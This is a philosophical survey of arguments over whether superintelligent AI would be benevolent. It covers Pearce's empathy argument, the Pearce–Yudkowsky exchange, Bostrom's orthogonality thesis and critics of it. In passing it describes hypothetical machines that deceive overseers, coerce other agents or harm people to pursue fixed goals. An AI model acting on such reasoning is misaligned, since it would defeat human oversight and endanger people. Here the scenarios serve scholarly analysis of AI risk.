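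Schopenhauer explained compassion using Kant's view that space and time belong to the way our minds perceive the world, and not to the world in itself. He argued that two people are distinct only because they occupy different places. If space is just a form of perception, so is their separateness, and a single being underlies both. On this view, a torturer and his victim are really one. The torturer does not see this, but a compassionate person does, even if she could never put it into words.

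Even if Kant was right about space, it doesn't follow that there is only one being beyond the world we perceive. If number belongs only to that world, "one" seems to describe what lies beyond it no better than "two" does. The theory also makes compassion look like self-interest. If the victim is me, I spare him for my own sake, and Schopenhauer said that acting for one's own sake has no moral worth. He also didn't think that knowing the theory would make anyone kinder, because he believed that character is inborn and that teaching can change the means people use but never what they want.

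### Pearce's argument

Pearce also thinks that selfishness rests on a mistake, but he does not need the doctrine that everyone is really one being. He expects technology to correct the mistake where teaching cannot. His essay on full-spectrum superintelligence gives the outline of the argument, and he filled in much of the detail in postings on LessWrong that appear in HedWeb's *Less wrong or horribly mistaken?* (2014). It goes roughly like this:

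1. To understand a feeling fully, a mind must represent what it is like to have it, as well as its causes and effects.
2. The badness of agony is part of what agony is like, so nobody can represent it fully and find it neutral or pleasant.
3. Caring more about one's own agony than about someone else's equal agony rests on an error of perspective.
4. A mind that understands others' feelings fully and is free of this error feels their pain as its own.
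5. So it cannot wantonly hurt them, whether by neglect or by design.

Pearce illustrates step 1 with bats, which find their way by echoes. A zoologist could predict every turn a bat makes and still have no idea what echolocation is like for the bat. Pearce says she is missing a fact about the world, and he thinks the same of anyone who knows pain only from the outside.

Sadists seem to refute step 2, since they know that their victims are suffering and enjoy it. Pearce replies that a sadist misrepresents the suffering. Natural opioids in his brain make the victim's panic seem pleasant to him, though nothing about it is pleasant. Pearce compares this to electrically stimulating part of the brain so that everything seems funny. A man stimulated this way might laugh at his own child drowning, though the drowning would not be funny.

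This reply confuses having an accurate picture of a feeling with reacting to it in a particular way. A football fan can enjoy the losing side's despair because she knows how bad it feels. Similarly, a sadist could picture his victim's panic accurately and be delighted by it. Pearce could say that nobody could stay delighted while feeling the panic at full strength, and that is plausible. But then the sadist's own panic would be what stops him, and accurate knowledge of the victim's panic would not have been enough.

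Pearce begins step 3 by observing that every creature seems to itself to be at the centre of the world. He calls this an illusion that natural selection favoured because it was useful. He compares a slave-owner with a woman who raids her own pension savings. In old age she will strongly prefer not to be poor, but she ignores that preference because she cannot feel it now. The slave-owner knows that his slaves want freedom more than he wants comfort, but he ignores their preference because he cannot feel it either. Pearce thinks that if her behaviour is irrational, so is the slave-owner's.

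Nagel compared persons with times in much the same way, and an egoist who resists his argument can also resist Pearce's. She can agree that she is not the centre of the universe and still care most about herself, just as a father can love his own daughter best without believing that she is the most important child on Earth. The illusion Pearce describes is a false belief, and partiality does not obviously depend on one.

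The word "wantonly" is important in step 5, because people who feel their own pain still run marathons, get tattoos and agree to operations. A mind that felt everyone's pain as its own could likewise cause pain for the sake of something it wanted more. The argument rules out indifference and cruelty for fun, but whether it rules out anything else depends on the mind's other goals.

Pearce accepts that such a mind need not favour human beings. He says it would be no more friendly to humans in particular than to "Aryans", and that it might turn a person's matter and energy into "a blissful smart angel". In the LessWrong postings, he could not rule out that it would convert us into utilitronium, much the same as Bostrom's hedonium. He added that if he expected a sudden explosion in machine intelligence and did not want to be converted, he might regard AI researchers who are classical utilitarians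 as a severe danger to humanity.

He also doubts that people would become kinder if they could read each other's minds. Many of our thoughts about each other are spiteful, and he expects that most relationships would collapse if we shared them all. His argument therefore needs the bias towards oneself to disappear along with the barriers between minds, and sharing feelings does not obviously remove that bias. A mind that shares everyone's feelings also shares the pleasure some people take in cruelty. If a huge crowd enjoys watching a man die in an arena, the mind feels both the crowd's enjoyment and the man's terror, and it needs some way to decide between them. If it just adds up pleasures and pains by their strength, the enjoyment of a large enough crowd might outweigh the man's terror.

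### The exchange with Yudkowsky

Pearce defended his view on LessWrong in 2013, in a discussion of a guide to decision theory. The guide's example of a rational choice was a woman called Jane choosing a hamburger. Pearce objected that Jane is irrational because she puts her weak preference for a burger above a cow's much stronger preference not to have its throat cut. Others replied that on the site "rationality" means believing what is true and getting what one wants, and that neither determines what a person should want.

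Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the site and writes about the dangers of AI, asked how this would work. For Pearce to be right, knowing some fact must at some point make a mind act in a certain way, however the mind is built. Yudkowsky did not see how knowing any fact could do this.

Pearce answered by describing a man whom experimenters have conditioned to value paperclips above everything else. If this man learned some neuroscience, he would discover that paperclips seem wonderful to him only because of his brain's pleasure centres. If drugs blocked this effect, he would be indifferent to paperclips. Pearce said that agony and bliss differ from paperclips because their value does not come from anything outside themselves.

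Yudkowsky said that this was the wrong kind of paperclip maximizer. His machine accurately predicts the results of its actions and always takes the action it expects to produce the most paperclips. It takes no pleasure in paperclips, so it has no pleasure to see through. To show that the machine is impossible, Pearce would have to show that no superintelligence could accurately work out how to get more paperclips. If a machine can work that out, an engineer can connect the answer to whatever controls its movements.

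Pearce accepted the idea of an unfeeling machine like this, but he had thought they were discussing one that also understood feelings from the inside. If the unfeeling machine somehow discovered what pain is like, he thought, it would have made one of the greatest possible discoveries about the natural world, and he could not see how its goals could stay the same. He wrote that anyone who isn't profoundly disturbed by torture "simply hasn't understood it".

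Yudkowsky replied that a machine can understand pain without feeling any. It could know how a person's brain produces pain, how badly the person wants it to stop, and why philosophers write about how hard the feeling is to describe. It could predict whatever the person did. He pointed out that he could model a paperclip maximizer this way without wanting paperclips himself.

He then objected that if, as Pearce held, nobody can understand a feeling without being moved by it, then nobody can understand what it is like to be a conscious paperclip maximizer without being driven to make paperclips above all else. Pearce did not want to make paperclips, so by his own standard he too was ignorant, in his case of what it is like to be such a maximizer.

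Pearce's first answer was that he had seen no evidence that a feeling of paperclip-value could exist apart from pleasure and pain. His best guess was that the natural world has a single scale of felt value, and that a machine that did not know about it could hardly count as superintelligent. His second answer granted that the feeling might exist. Humans would then be partly ignorant, and the remedy would be to add the missing capacity to our brains, as we might add echolocation to understand bats. But a single mind could then have both kinds of value, and Pearce admitted that he was "floundering" and did not know how it would choose between them.

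Yudkowsky's objection can be made with heroin instead of paperclips. Addicts feel a craving that drives them to take the drug. By Pearce's standard, a mind that fully understood this craving would feel it, and so would want heroin for itself. Pearce could reply that the mind would also feel the misery of addiction and would weigh it against the craving. That is a reasonable answer, but it makes benevolence depend on how the mind weighs feelings as well as on whether it shares them.

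A commenter called Kawoomba offered a half-joking argument in support of Pearce. If the machine predicts people by simulating them in enough detail, the simulated people may really suffer, and since they are part of the machine, the machine suffers. Another commenter accepted that part of the machine might suffer, but replied that this would not change what the machine does unless that part had some control over the machine's plans or movements. Similarly, if an anaesthetist blocks the signal from a patient's terribly painful damaged nerve, the patient's brain goes on making plans as if nothing were wrong.

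Another participant, ArisKatsaris, said that the two sides were arguing about the word "understand". One side used it to mean modelling and predicting, and the other used it to include suffering when others suffer. Pearce replied that his sense of the word was richer and did not depend on moral realism. ArisKatsaris was partly right, because if we used different words for the two things, Pearce and Yudkowsky could agree that a mind might predict suffering without sharing it, and that such a mind might be very dangerous.

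Another commenter distinguished two disagreements that would remain. The first is whether anyone can feel anguish without wanting it to stop. If nobody can, a mind that really felt another's anguish would have at least some wish to end it. Pearce's argument depends on nobody being able to, but some of what he said in the exchange makes this harder to maintain. He argued that pleasure and motivation can occur separately in the brain, since heroin is said to produce bliss without desire, and raising dopamine while blocking opioids can produce desire without pleasure. If bliss does not have to make anyone want anything, one can ask why agony must. Yudkowsky answered that the thought of the bliss makes people want heroin again afterwards. This still connects pleasure and motivation, but more loosely than Pearce's argument requires.

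The second disagreement is whether a mind has to feel a state to know all the facts about it. Yudkowsky suggested that people think it does because they project their own motivation onto other minds. When happiness feels compelling to them, their minds are registering their own motivation to seek it. They know happiness as that feeling of being compelled, so when they imagine another mind understanding happiness, they imagine it being compelled too. He said he had once found Pearce's view convincing but had given it up in 2003. According to HedWeb, Pearce replied "Maybe so!" to the charge that he was mistaking a feature of his own mind for a feature of all minds, but he did not withdraw the argument.

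Pearce's argument does not rule out Yudkowsky's machine, since he never gave a reason to think that nobody could build it. Years earlier, in the interview *Worlds of Suffering* (2008), Alan Dawrst, who worked on reducing suffering, had admitted that he could say nothing to a paperclip maximizer that would make it start caring about suffering.

One critic accepted part of Pearce's view, agreeing that a machine which experienced others' suffering as he described would prefer not to cause it, other things being equal. But the critic added that the machine might cause the suffering anyway if this produced enough paperclips, just as people put up with suffering for something they value. On this version of the claim, complete empathy gives a mind a reason to be kind, but the strength of that reason depends on the mind's other goals.

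### Does good prediction require empathy?

If a mind could become highly intelligent without ever sharing feelings, Pearce's argument would apply only to minds that someone had designed to share them. This worry underlies Worley's objection that Pearce takes the human way of modelling others for granted. Humans may model others on themselves because this ability could evolve without much change to the brain. Our ancestors could already feel fear, so they could use the same brain to imagine being afraid and predict what a frightened neighbour would do. A machine that felt no fear could not use this method.

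The commenter algekalipso replied to Worley that an unfeeling machine, however powerful, could not explore kinds of experience that evolution never made use of. Algekalipso added that a mind that understood every point of view would give up the ordinary belief that each of us is a separate subject who lasts through a lifetime. If it was rational, it would then aim at the well-being of all sentient creatures. This version is closer to Schopenhauer's argument and has the same weakness. Someone who stops believing in separate selves loses one reason to favour herself but does not automatically gain a reason to care about anybody.

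In his 2026 essay *Why superintelligence is necessarily empathetic*, the software entrepreneur Aaron White argued that any sufficiently intelligent mind would have to develop empathy. LessWrong's automated filter rejected the essay, so it has had little expert criticism, but it plainly states an idea that many people find attractive. White starts from the view that intelligence means modelling the world accurately. The world contains other minds, whose behaviour depends on beliefs, fears and wishes that nobody can observe directly. A machine cannot predict what they will do in a new situation from a table of their past behaviour. It has to simulate how they think and feel, and White says that such a simulation is functionally the same as empathy. He calls his conclusion the Empathy Constraint.

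White considers con artists, who predict people well but do not care about them. He answers that con artists have only a partial model of people, good enough for the situations they exploit. A superintelligence needs a complete model because it has to predict people in every situation.

However, prediction does not always require simulation. Mathematicians have proved that number sequences called Goodstein sequences always reach zero, although some take an unimaginable number of steps. A program that prints "0" therefore correctly predicts where each one ends without working through it. In the 2013 discussion, a commenter used these sequences to argue that a model can match something's behaviour without copying its inner workings. People are harder to predict than these sequences, and perhaps no shortcut exists for them, but White would need to show that.

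White acknowledges that even a full simulation would give the machine only cognitive empathy. He argues that the machine would still be kind, because indifference would be incoherent. Suffering is important in the machine's model because it explains so much of what people do. If the machine's decisions gave suffering no weight, they would contradict its model.

But something can be important for prediction without being important as an aim. A general besieging a city pays close attention to hunger inside the walls. He knows how many days of bread remain and how long parents will watch their children starve before they open the gates. He gives hunger a great deal of weight in his decisions because he is using it to win, and nothing in his thinking is incoherent.

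White admits that there is a gap between modelling and caring. A chess grandmaster, he notes, can model her opponent's plans perfectly without helping him to win. He therefore adds three pressures that he thinks would push a machine from one to the other:

- A machine that improves itself will find it costly to keep its goals apart from its model of the world, and goals that depend on crude categories will break down as its understanding improves.
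- A machine can never be sure that it is the most powerful agent around, so it has reason to build a reputation for cooperating.
- Suffering people resist and behave unpredictably, which makes the world harder to control, whereas people who are doing well cooperate.

The second and third give the machine reasons to treat people well only as a means to something else, which is not benevolence. Those reasons also disappear if it can get its way more easily by other means, such as killing people so that they can't resist or sedating them so that they are predictable. To support the first, White cites Roger Conant and Ross Ashby's 1970 theorem that every good regulator of a system must contain a model of it. But the theorem doesn't specify the state in which the regulator keeps the system. A prison governor and a doctor, for example, may need equally good models of the same man. The point about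 crude categories is similar to Petersen's question of what counts as a paperclip, but a machine could respond by adopting a more precise definition.

White concludes that empathy is an "attractor", a condition minds tend towards as they grow more intelligent, but acknowledges that he has not proved it necessary. His argument supports at most the weakest reading of the claim, that understanding tends to make minds kinder. The examples of the general and the con artist give some reason to doubt even that.

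### Firth's ideal observer

Long before anyone argued about superintelligence, moral philosophers had described a mind rather like Pearce's for a different purpose. In "Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer" (1952), the American philosopher Roderick Firth used one to explain what moral words mean. To call an act right, on his theory, is roughly to say that any ideal observer would approve of it. He gave the observer these traits:

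- It is omniscient about non-moral facts. Firth leaves moral facts out because including them would make the definition circular.
- It is "omnipercipient", meaning that it can imagine any fact, including what someone is going through, as vividly as if it were perceiving it.
- It is disinterested. It does not favour any person, group or country just for being that particular one.
- It is dispassionate, so it has no jealousy, love or hatred directed at particular individuals as such.
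- It is consistent, and always reacts in the same way to the same act.
- In other respects it is a normal human being.

The first two traits cover much of what Pearce means by full understanding, but Firth lists impartiality separately, in the third and fourth. If vivid and complete knowledge were enough to remove all bias towards oneself, as Pearce thinks, the third and fourth traits would add nothing. The last trait also matters, because the observer's tendency to approve of kindness comes from normal human psychology. A paperclip maximizer with the first five traits but not the last might approve of something other than kindness.

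Firth's definition of rightness does not require an ideal observer to exist, and it does not specify how one would behave. An economist could define a fair price as the one that fully informed buyers and sellers would agree on, without claiming that anyone who knew this price would charge it. Similarly, an ideal observer might disapprove of letting a child drown and still not rescue the child. To show that it would act, one would have to add that its approval always motivates it strongly enough. This is again the dispute between internalists and externalists, which Firth's theory does not settle.

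Ideal observers might not all agree. Richard Brandt, another American philosopher, pointed out in 1955 that two people could have all of Firth's traits and react differently, perhaps because they had grown up differently. If so, some acts would be neither right nor wrong on Firth's definition, and complete empathy would not lead every mind to the same judgement.

### Can one mind take in every life?

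Other philosophers have doubted whether such a mind is possible, or whether it would judge well. They were mostly discussing theories of well-being that define a person's good as what she would want for herself if she were fully informed. To choose between life as a nun and life as a jazz singer, for example, she would have to know vividly what each was like. Pearce's superintelligence and Firth's observer would have to know this about every life.

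David Sobel, in "Full Information Accounts of Well-Being" (1994), argued that a mind cannot know some lives from the inside while also knowing others. Someone who grew up in a closed religious community, and has never seriously imagined living elsewhere, experiences her days as she does partly because she doesn't know the alternatives. A mind that remembers ten thousand other lives cannot experience her days the same way. It might live her life first, forget it, live the next one, and recover all the memories at the end, but Sobel saw no reason to trust the judgement of the mind that resulted. A mind that had known far richer lives might also see an ordinary one as we see life after a severe brain injury, and conclude that the person would be better off dead. Pearce comes uncomfortably close to this conclusion when he doubts that a benevolent superintelligence would want to keep us as we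 are.

Connie Rosati objects in "Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good" (1995) that what a life is like depends on the character of the person living it. A shy man and an outgoing one, for example, experience the same party very differently. To know such different lives from the inside, a mind would have to be shy and outgoing, devout and sceptical, patient and hot-tempered. It is hard to see what its own point of view would be if it took on all these traits at once, but if it kept a character of its own, it would see every other life through that character.

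Allan Gibbard doubted that vivid information always improves judgement. In *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings* (1990), he suggested that someone who vividly pictured what goes on inside people's bodies might become unable to bear eating in company. Her picture would be accurate, but it would be odd to conclude that she has reason to eat alone. He also imagined an honest official who might take a bribe if he dwelt on everything the money could buy. Facts we picture vividly can influence us more than others, even when they matter less.

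Pearce can reply that some of these problems come from the limits of human brains. A much larger mind would have a better memory and could remember ten thousand lives without going mad. He can also say that pain is easier to judge than a whole life, since nobody needs to compare a nun with a jazz singer to know that burning someone is bad. This is a good reply if he only wants to show that the mind would not hurt anyone wantonly, but it helps less when the mind has to decide how billions of lives should go, or what to do when helping one person means harming another.

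Some pains also depend on ignorance. Suppose a girl lies awake in hospital, terrified that she is going to die, and her doctor has just read a test result showing that her lump is harmless. A mind that knows the result cannot feel her terror quite as she does, because it knows she isn't dying. If it forgets the result to share her terror completely, it no longer knows the one thing that would help her. It could let only part of itself forget. But then, as with the suffering people inside Kawoomba's machine, whether her terror affects what the mind does depends on how that part is connected to the rest.

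## The view that neither is enough

The rationalist thinks a mind's final aims follow from what it knows and how it reasons, and the believer in complete empathy thinks they follow from what it feels when others suffer. Their opponents think aims are independent of all these things, so two minds could know the same facts, reason equally well and even feel the same pains, while one was kind and the other cruel. Most of their arguments are about knowledge and reasoning, and the best known comes from Hume.

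### Hume's scratched finger

Hume wrote in the *Treatise* that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of his finger. A belief can be false because it represents the world as being a certain way. Hume thought that desires, such as thirst, do not represent anything, so they cannot be true or false. Since we can use reason only to discover what is true or false, he concluded that no desire can be contrary to reason.

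Hume allowed that people loosely call a desire or fear unreasonable when it rests on a false belief or leads someone to choose means that won't work. A woman might hear her cat downstairs and fear it is a burglar, or a man who wants to get to York might board the train to Bristol. Hume said that, strictly speaking, only the belief is at fault, and that the person's feelings change once they learn the truth.

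Hume was not defending selfishness, though the remark can sound that way. He went straight on to say that it is no more contrary to reason to accept his own total ruin in order to spare a stranger the slightest unease. He added that reason does not even forbid him to prefer what he knows to be his own lesser good. If he is right, Sidgwick's egoist is no more rational than anyone else. Hume still thought it unacceptable to destroy the world for the sake of a finger. He traced moral condemnation to feeling, so he could condemn a man who would do this as strongly as anyone could.

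Hume did not think people are like this. In *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), he asked whether anyone out walking would tread on a stranger's gouty toes as readily as on the pavement. He doubted that any human being had ever felt malice that was wholly unprovoked and served no other purpose. His remark is therefore an objection to the claim that every possible mind with good information and good reasoning must be benevolent, but not to the claim that minds like ours tend to be kind. Hume largely accepted the second claim, though he attributed the kindness to sympathy.

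Defenders of the guise of the good reject his starting point. If wanting revenge involves seeing it as good, and revenge is not good, then the desire contains a mistake that better thinking might correct.

### Caligula and other coherent eccentrics

Gibbard described his coherent Caligula in a 1999 article on Korsgaard's lectures. Unlike the vain and erratic emperor the ancient historians describe, this Caligula knows exactly what his victims go through, his plans work, and none of his aims conflict. However long he reflects, he still wants as much suffering as possible. We can easily call him cruel, but it is hard to find a factual or logical mistake in his thinking.

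Gibbard was not defending Caligula. On Gibbard's theory, calling an aim unreasonable roughly amounts to expressing one's own norms or plans about what to aim at, so he could condemn him without showing that Caligula had overlooked anything.

Suppose Caligula also has empathy, and feels every pain he causes as sharply as his victims do. He then has a motive to stop, but a stronger motive can outweigh it. A hunger striker feels the full force of his hunger and still refuses to eat. If Caligula wants suffering badly enough, he may put up with feeling it himself. If such a Caligula is possible, he is a counterexample to both views.

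Sharon Street calls such people "ideally coherent eccentrics" in her article "In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference" (2009). She thinks that what a person has reason to do depends on that person's own values and what follows from them. It seems to follow that a coherent Caligula has good reason to torture people, and many philosophers take this as proof that her theory is wrong. Street accepts the consequence and argues that it seems absurd mainly because we don't imagine these characters fully. We picture an ordinary man with one horrible quirk that conflicts with many of his other values. A Caligula without those other values would be more like a visitor from another planet, and it is less obvious that he would be making a mistake, though the rest of us would still have every reason to stop him.

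She defends Parfit's man, who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays, in the same way. To imagine him as Parfit described him, we have to take away the dread we would expect on Monday night and the horrified memory of last Tuesday that would make him resolve never to go through that again. At a minute to midnight on Monday he is calm about the operation, and a minute later he is terrified. On Wednesday he remembers screaming, but the memory has no effect on what he arranges for the following week. This is so unlike any human life that our sense of what would be foolish for us may be a poor guide to what is foolish for him. That doesn't answer Petersen's complaint that the man knows he will want to cancel when Tuesday comes. Someone who sides with Street can reply that his attitudes fit together on any given day, and that reason doesn't require Monday's to agree with Tuesday's, but they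 must then also stop calling ordinary imprudence irrational.

It is unclear whether such characters are possible. People can describe impossible things, such as a largest prime number, without noticing the contradiction. The American philosopher Donald Davidson argued that we can credit a creature with beliefs and desires only if most of them make sense to us. This may be a problem for the man with the Tuesdays, but it is less of one for Caligula, because people understand cruelty and he would eat, sleep and avoid assassins for the usual reasons. The claim that he would keep his aim after any amount of reflection is more doubtful. Nobody has observed this, and rationalists say it could not happen. Gibbard's example makes the Humean view clear, but a rationalist will not accept it as proof.

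Moral realists can also reply that Caligula is coherent, but that coherence isn't enough. In *On What Matters* (2011), Parfit argued that everyone has a reason to avoid future agony, whatever they happen to want, and that a theory on which some people have no such reason must be false. For a comparison with belief, imagine a man who takes every past event as evidence that it won't happen again. Each sunrise makes him more confident that tomorrow will be dark. When someone points out that his method has always failed, he replies that it is therefore due to succeed. His beliefs may all fit together, but he is hopeless at finding out about the world. If a set of beliefs can be coherent and still unreasonable, perhaps a set of aims can be too.

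Humeans answer that events prove this man wrong every morning, but nothing comparable happens to Caligula, whose plans succeed. Realists think something does go wrong in Caligula's case, because people are in agony. But if the realists won this argument, they would show only that Caligula is unreasonable. They would not show that he couldn't exist, or that a mind good at everything else would notice the reasons he ignores.

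### Bostrom's thesis

Bostrom (2012) sets aside the dispute about reasonableness. In *The Superintelligent Will*, where he introduced the orthogonality thesis, he defines intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. He avoids the word "rationality" because some philosophers use it to mean more than this. He asks readers to picture intelligence and final goals as the two axes of a graph, with a possible mind at more or less any point. One such mind might be extremely good at counting the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay and have no other goal.

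"More or less" covers some exceptions. A very simple mind could not hold a very complicated goal in memory, and an intelligent mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. Bostrom also says the thesis is only about what is possible. It does not imply that anyone knows how to give a machine the goal they want.

If beliefs never motivate anyone without a desire, as Hume held, then knowledge alone cannot make a mind benevolent, and this would support the thesis. But Bostrom argues that the thesis could be true even if Hume was wrong, and gives three ways in which this might happen:

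1. Moral beliefs might motivate by themselves, but the mind might have other desires strong enough to override them.
2. A mind might become as intelligent as one likes without ever acquiring the beliefs that motivate.
3. Someone might build a powerful system so alien that it had nothing like human beliefs and desires.

He adds that even if moral facts exist and nobody can fully understand them without acting on them, a superb planner might lack the faculty needed to understand them.

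The second and third possibilities do little to weaken the claim that a well-informed, empathic and rational mind must be benevolent, because such a mind has the relevant information and feels what others feel. The first is a stronger objection, since it allows that a mind could know cruelty is wrong and be moved by this, but still be cruel because it wants something else more. To answer it, a rationalist needs moral knowledge to outweigh every contrary desire.

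### Could anyone build such a mind?

Critics of the Caligula example can say that nobody has shown he is possible. Stuart Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, tried to answer this kind of doubt by describing how to construct minds with almost any goal. He concedes that the thesis that a highly intelligent mind could have any goal is false if taken literally. A mind might want to prove a mathematical statement that a more intelligent version of itself could not prove, so becoming more intelligent would put its goal out of reach. Another goal might be so complicated that writing it down would take five planets' worth of material. He excludes goals that refer to the mind's own intelligence and goals too complicated to use, and argues that highly intelligent agents could have more or less any other goal.

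Armstrong's first example is AIXI, a mathematical description of an ideal agent. AIXI maximizes whatever reward signal it receives, so it can be given any goal toward which progress can be measured. No computer could run AIXI, so Armstrong imagines a similar agent with unlimited resources designing a smaller one that could exist in our world and would pursue the same goal. If the design would succeed, the smaller agent is possible, even though the designer isn't. Anyone who thinks that no efficient agent could have a certain goal must therefore think that this designer would fail, and that a human society would fail too, even with a million years, huge resources and a strong motive to succeed.

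Armstrong makes the same point about superintelligent machines with an "oracle", a machine that does nothing but answer questions accurately. Suppose a man of ordinary intelligence wants to ruin a rival country. He asks the oracle what each of a thousand possible steps would do, then takes the most damaging one. Together, the man and the oracle are a superintelligent agent with a vicious goal. To rule this out, one has to say that an accurate answering machine is impossible, or that it would refuse to answer him. Armstrong thinks this is hard to believe because any intelligent agent has to predict the results of its own actions anyway, and it would be strange if that ability worked only for certain goals.

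Another construction uses a threat. A man with a gun to his head will do things he would never otherwise do, without becoming any less intelligent. Armstrong proposes a program in which a simple part checks progress towards the goal and threatens to erase a clever part if there isn't enough. He compares this to employees who do terrible work for a wage, such as organizing the logistics of a genocide. The clever part could even have a good deal of empathy, and might carry out every order while hating it.

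Armstrong does not claim to have proved the thesis for machines that people could build. Some of his methods rely on overseers who check what a superintelligent machine is doing, and he admits that these methods would fail if the machine could trick any overseer. His constructions also have little bearing on Pearce's kind of mind. Pearce already accepts that an unfeeling machine could be very powerful, and the oracle need not feel anything. The construction with the threat is harder for him to answer, because it suggests that a mind could feel others' pain and still do harm out of fear for itself. Pearce could reply that such a mind is still biased towards itself and so lacks the full understanding he describes.

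### Three routes to benevolence

A less abstract approach is to ask how intelligence might lead to benevolence and where each route might fail. Fox and Shulman (2010), in *Superintelligence does not imply benevolence*, considered three routes. An intelligent agent might treat people well because doing so benefits the agent, it might acquire a lasting disposition to treat them well, or it might come to value their welfare for its own sake. They concluded that none of these is likely to make a highly intelligent machine benevolent unless its designers plan for it.

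The first route is self-interest. A shopkeeper who cheats customers loses them, so a clever shopkeeper is honest. JoshuaFox's wiki entry on benevolence, which draws on the paper, lists several such motives, including favours in return, a good reputation, and fear of punishment. All of them depend on other people being able to reward or retaliate. A machine far more powerful than human beings would have nothing to fear from them and little to gain, so these motives would disappear.

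The second route relies on the fact that people try to judge each other's characters. If customers can tell an honest man from one who is honest only while it benefits him, being honest is useful. Bostrom describes a similar case for machines, in which a program that lets others inspect its goals might adopt keeping its word as a final goal, because they would then trust it with better deals. This could produce a lasting disposition, but only if others can inspect the machine and the machine needs their trust. An agent that needs trading partners for only a year also has reason to acquire a disposition that lasts only that long.

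Only the third route leads to benevolence in the sense used here. People sometimes start being kind for advantage and end up caring about kindness itself, a change that the wiki entry associates with Kant. Fox and Shulman think a powerful machine is unlikely to change in this way because, as Häggström also argues, it would judge any new goal by the goal it already has. This reasoning assumes that the machine chooses its goals. People who come to love a stepchild don't do so by calculating whether love would serve their previous aims, and a machine whose goals could drift in this way might change before it noticed.

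Lincoln Cannon (2010), in *Can non-benevolent super-intelligence persist?*, objected to parts of a lecture Fox gave on the paper. (He is not the Michael Cannon who wrote with Vincent Müller.) Fox had cited people's treatment of horses to show how little the weak can expect from the strong. Cannon answered that the animal rights movement has been growing, even though horses cannot reward or punish anyone. This is a good counterexample to the idea that kindness to the weak always depends on their power. But the people who campaigned for horses already felt compassion for animals, so it doesn't show that intelligence alone would have produced that compassion.

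Cannon also doubted that an inflexible mind should be called superintelligent. A machine whose goal is to win at chess might destroy everything that makes chess possible. That would be stupid, but a cleverer machine would avoid it by keeping a board and an opponent, and would not need to help anyone else. Cannon still agreed with Fox that engineers should not count on benevolence to emerge by itself.

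### Would a better moral thinker want better things?

Müller and Cannon object that people who warn about dangerous machines use "intelligence" in two senses. They set out the warning as an argument with two premises. The first is that superintelligent machines are a realistic prospect and would be beyond human control. The second is that any level of intelligence can go with any goals. In the first premise, intelligence means the ability to outdo people in virtually every domain, which would include ethics, while in the second it means the ability to achieve a given goal. In their view, only a machine without the wider abilities described in the first premise would keep a goal like making paperclips.

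Häggström replies that every kind of intelligence serves some goal, so the argument needs only one sense of the word. He imagines a machine whose goal is to produce paperclips meeting a stronger machine whose goal is to preserve ecosystems. The stronger machine threatens to destroy every paperclip it finds unless the other adopts its goal, and promises to maintain a heap of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips if it does. The paperclip machine works out that surrender would lead to more paperclips, so it changes its goal. It can therefore think about its final goal and even give it up, but it makes that decision by the number of paperclips that would result.

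Müller and Cannon find it arbitrary to suppose that a machine built to win at Go might think of robbing a bank to bribe its opponent but never realize that killing everyone is bad. Häggström answers that the machine could consider the idea, but whether it would accept it depends on whether it is true, since greater intelligence also makes a mind less likely to believe that the moon is made of green cheese. If "bad" means "leads to fewer wins at Go", the idea may be false. If it means "leads to less pleasure and more suffering", the idea is true, but the machine may not care. Neither definition captures the sense Müller and Cannon need, in which calling something bad implies that everyone has a reason to avoid it. Häggström recognizes this and turns to moral realism, where his answer depends on doubting that the three conditions he sets out for a rationalist all hold. The disagreement about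 two senses of intelligence therefore depends on the older disagreement about whether moral facts can motivate any mind that knows them.

Dung makes a simpler distinction between being good at moral reasoning and wanting to act on it. He allows that a superintelligent machine might write the best ethics papers in the world and be able to answer any question about what it ought to do, yet have no desire to do it. He says the orthogonality thesis separates intelligence from final goals, so it is compatible with intelligent minds being good at ethics.

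Dung applies this distinction to an argument by the philosopher Peter Railton, who suggested that learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to moral considerations may depend on each other. Railton pointed to psychopaths, who seem to have cognitive deficits as well as moral ones. If he is right, it would be hard to remove a machine's moral sensitivity without damaging its general intelligence. Dung's distinction does not fully answer this, because Railton seems to mean more by responding to moral considerations than giving correct answers about them. Dung says that critics of the thesis should try to show that a mind cannot acquire certain abilities without having certain goals, and Railton's suggestion could be developed into such an argument. But it would need evidence from nonhuman minds, since the two kinds of learning might depend on each other only in humans.

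People reconsider their final goals, so one might expect a superintelligent machine to do the same. Dung replies that our most basic goals may be biological drives, and that nobody can get rid of the need for oxygen by reflecting on it. This reply works only if most of what people live for doesn't count as a final goal. A monk who gives up his career, family and old ambitions still needs oxygen, but it would be odd to say that his final goals have not changed.

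Dung also considers an argument from motivational internalism. If there are moral truths, as moral realism holds, a superintelligent machine could presumably discover them, and internalism implies that its moral judgements would then motivate it. In a 2020 survey of philosophers that Dung cites, about 65 per cent of specialists in metaethics accepted or leaned towards moral realism. About 41 per cent accepted or leaned towards internalism, and 45 per cent towards externalism.

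He answers that internalism is a claim about what counts as a moral judgement. Suppose a machine tells everyone that killing is wrong and then kills them all. An internalist will say that it never sincerely judged killing to be wrong, because it had no motivation to avoid it. This corrects our description of the machine but does nothing to stop it. A rationalist can reply that the machine is missing some knowledge, since it doesn't fully grasp what "wrong" means. But it knows enough to predict what people will say about right and wrong, and to get what it wants. On this account, it lacks a state of mind that only someone who already has the motivation can be in.

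### Possible minds and likely minds

One can accept that a brilliant and cruel mind is possible and still doubt that one will ever exist. The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, treats the two questions separately. The first claim in its section *Instrumental Convergence* is that a superintelligent machine could in principle have any final goal. The second is that machines built by current methods could end up with an enormous variety of goals, which researchers would find hard to predict or control. Nothing in Hume, Gibbard or Bostrom's thesis establishes the second claim.

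Critics of the second claim say that the number of possible goals matters little, because training does not pick a goal at random. In "Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom" (2024), the AI researchers Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope point out that the vast majority of the ways a neural network could fit its training examples would fail on new examples. Networks usually succeed anyway, so counting the possibilities is a bad way to predict what training will produce. Language models also learn from an enormous amount of human writing, which is full of people's ideas about what is worth wanting. Bostrom concedes that a digital copy of a human brain might inherit the motives of the person it came from, although he warns that copying or later improvements could corrupt them.

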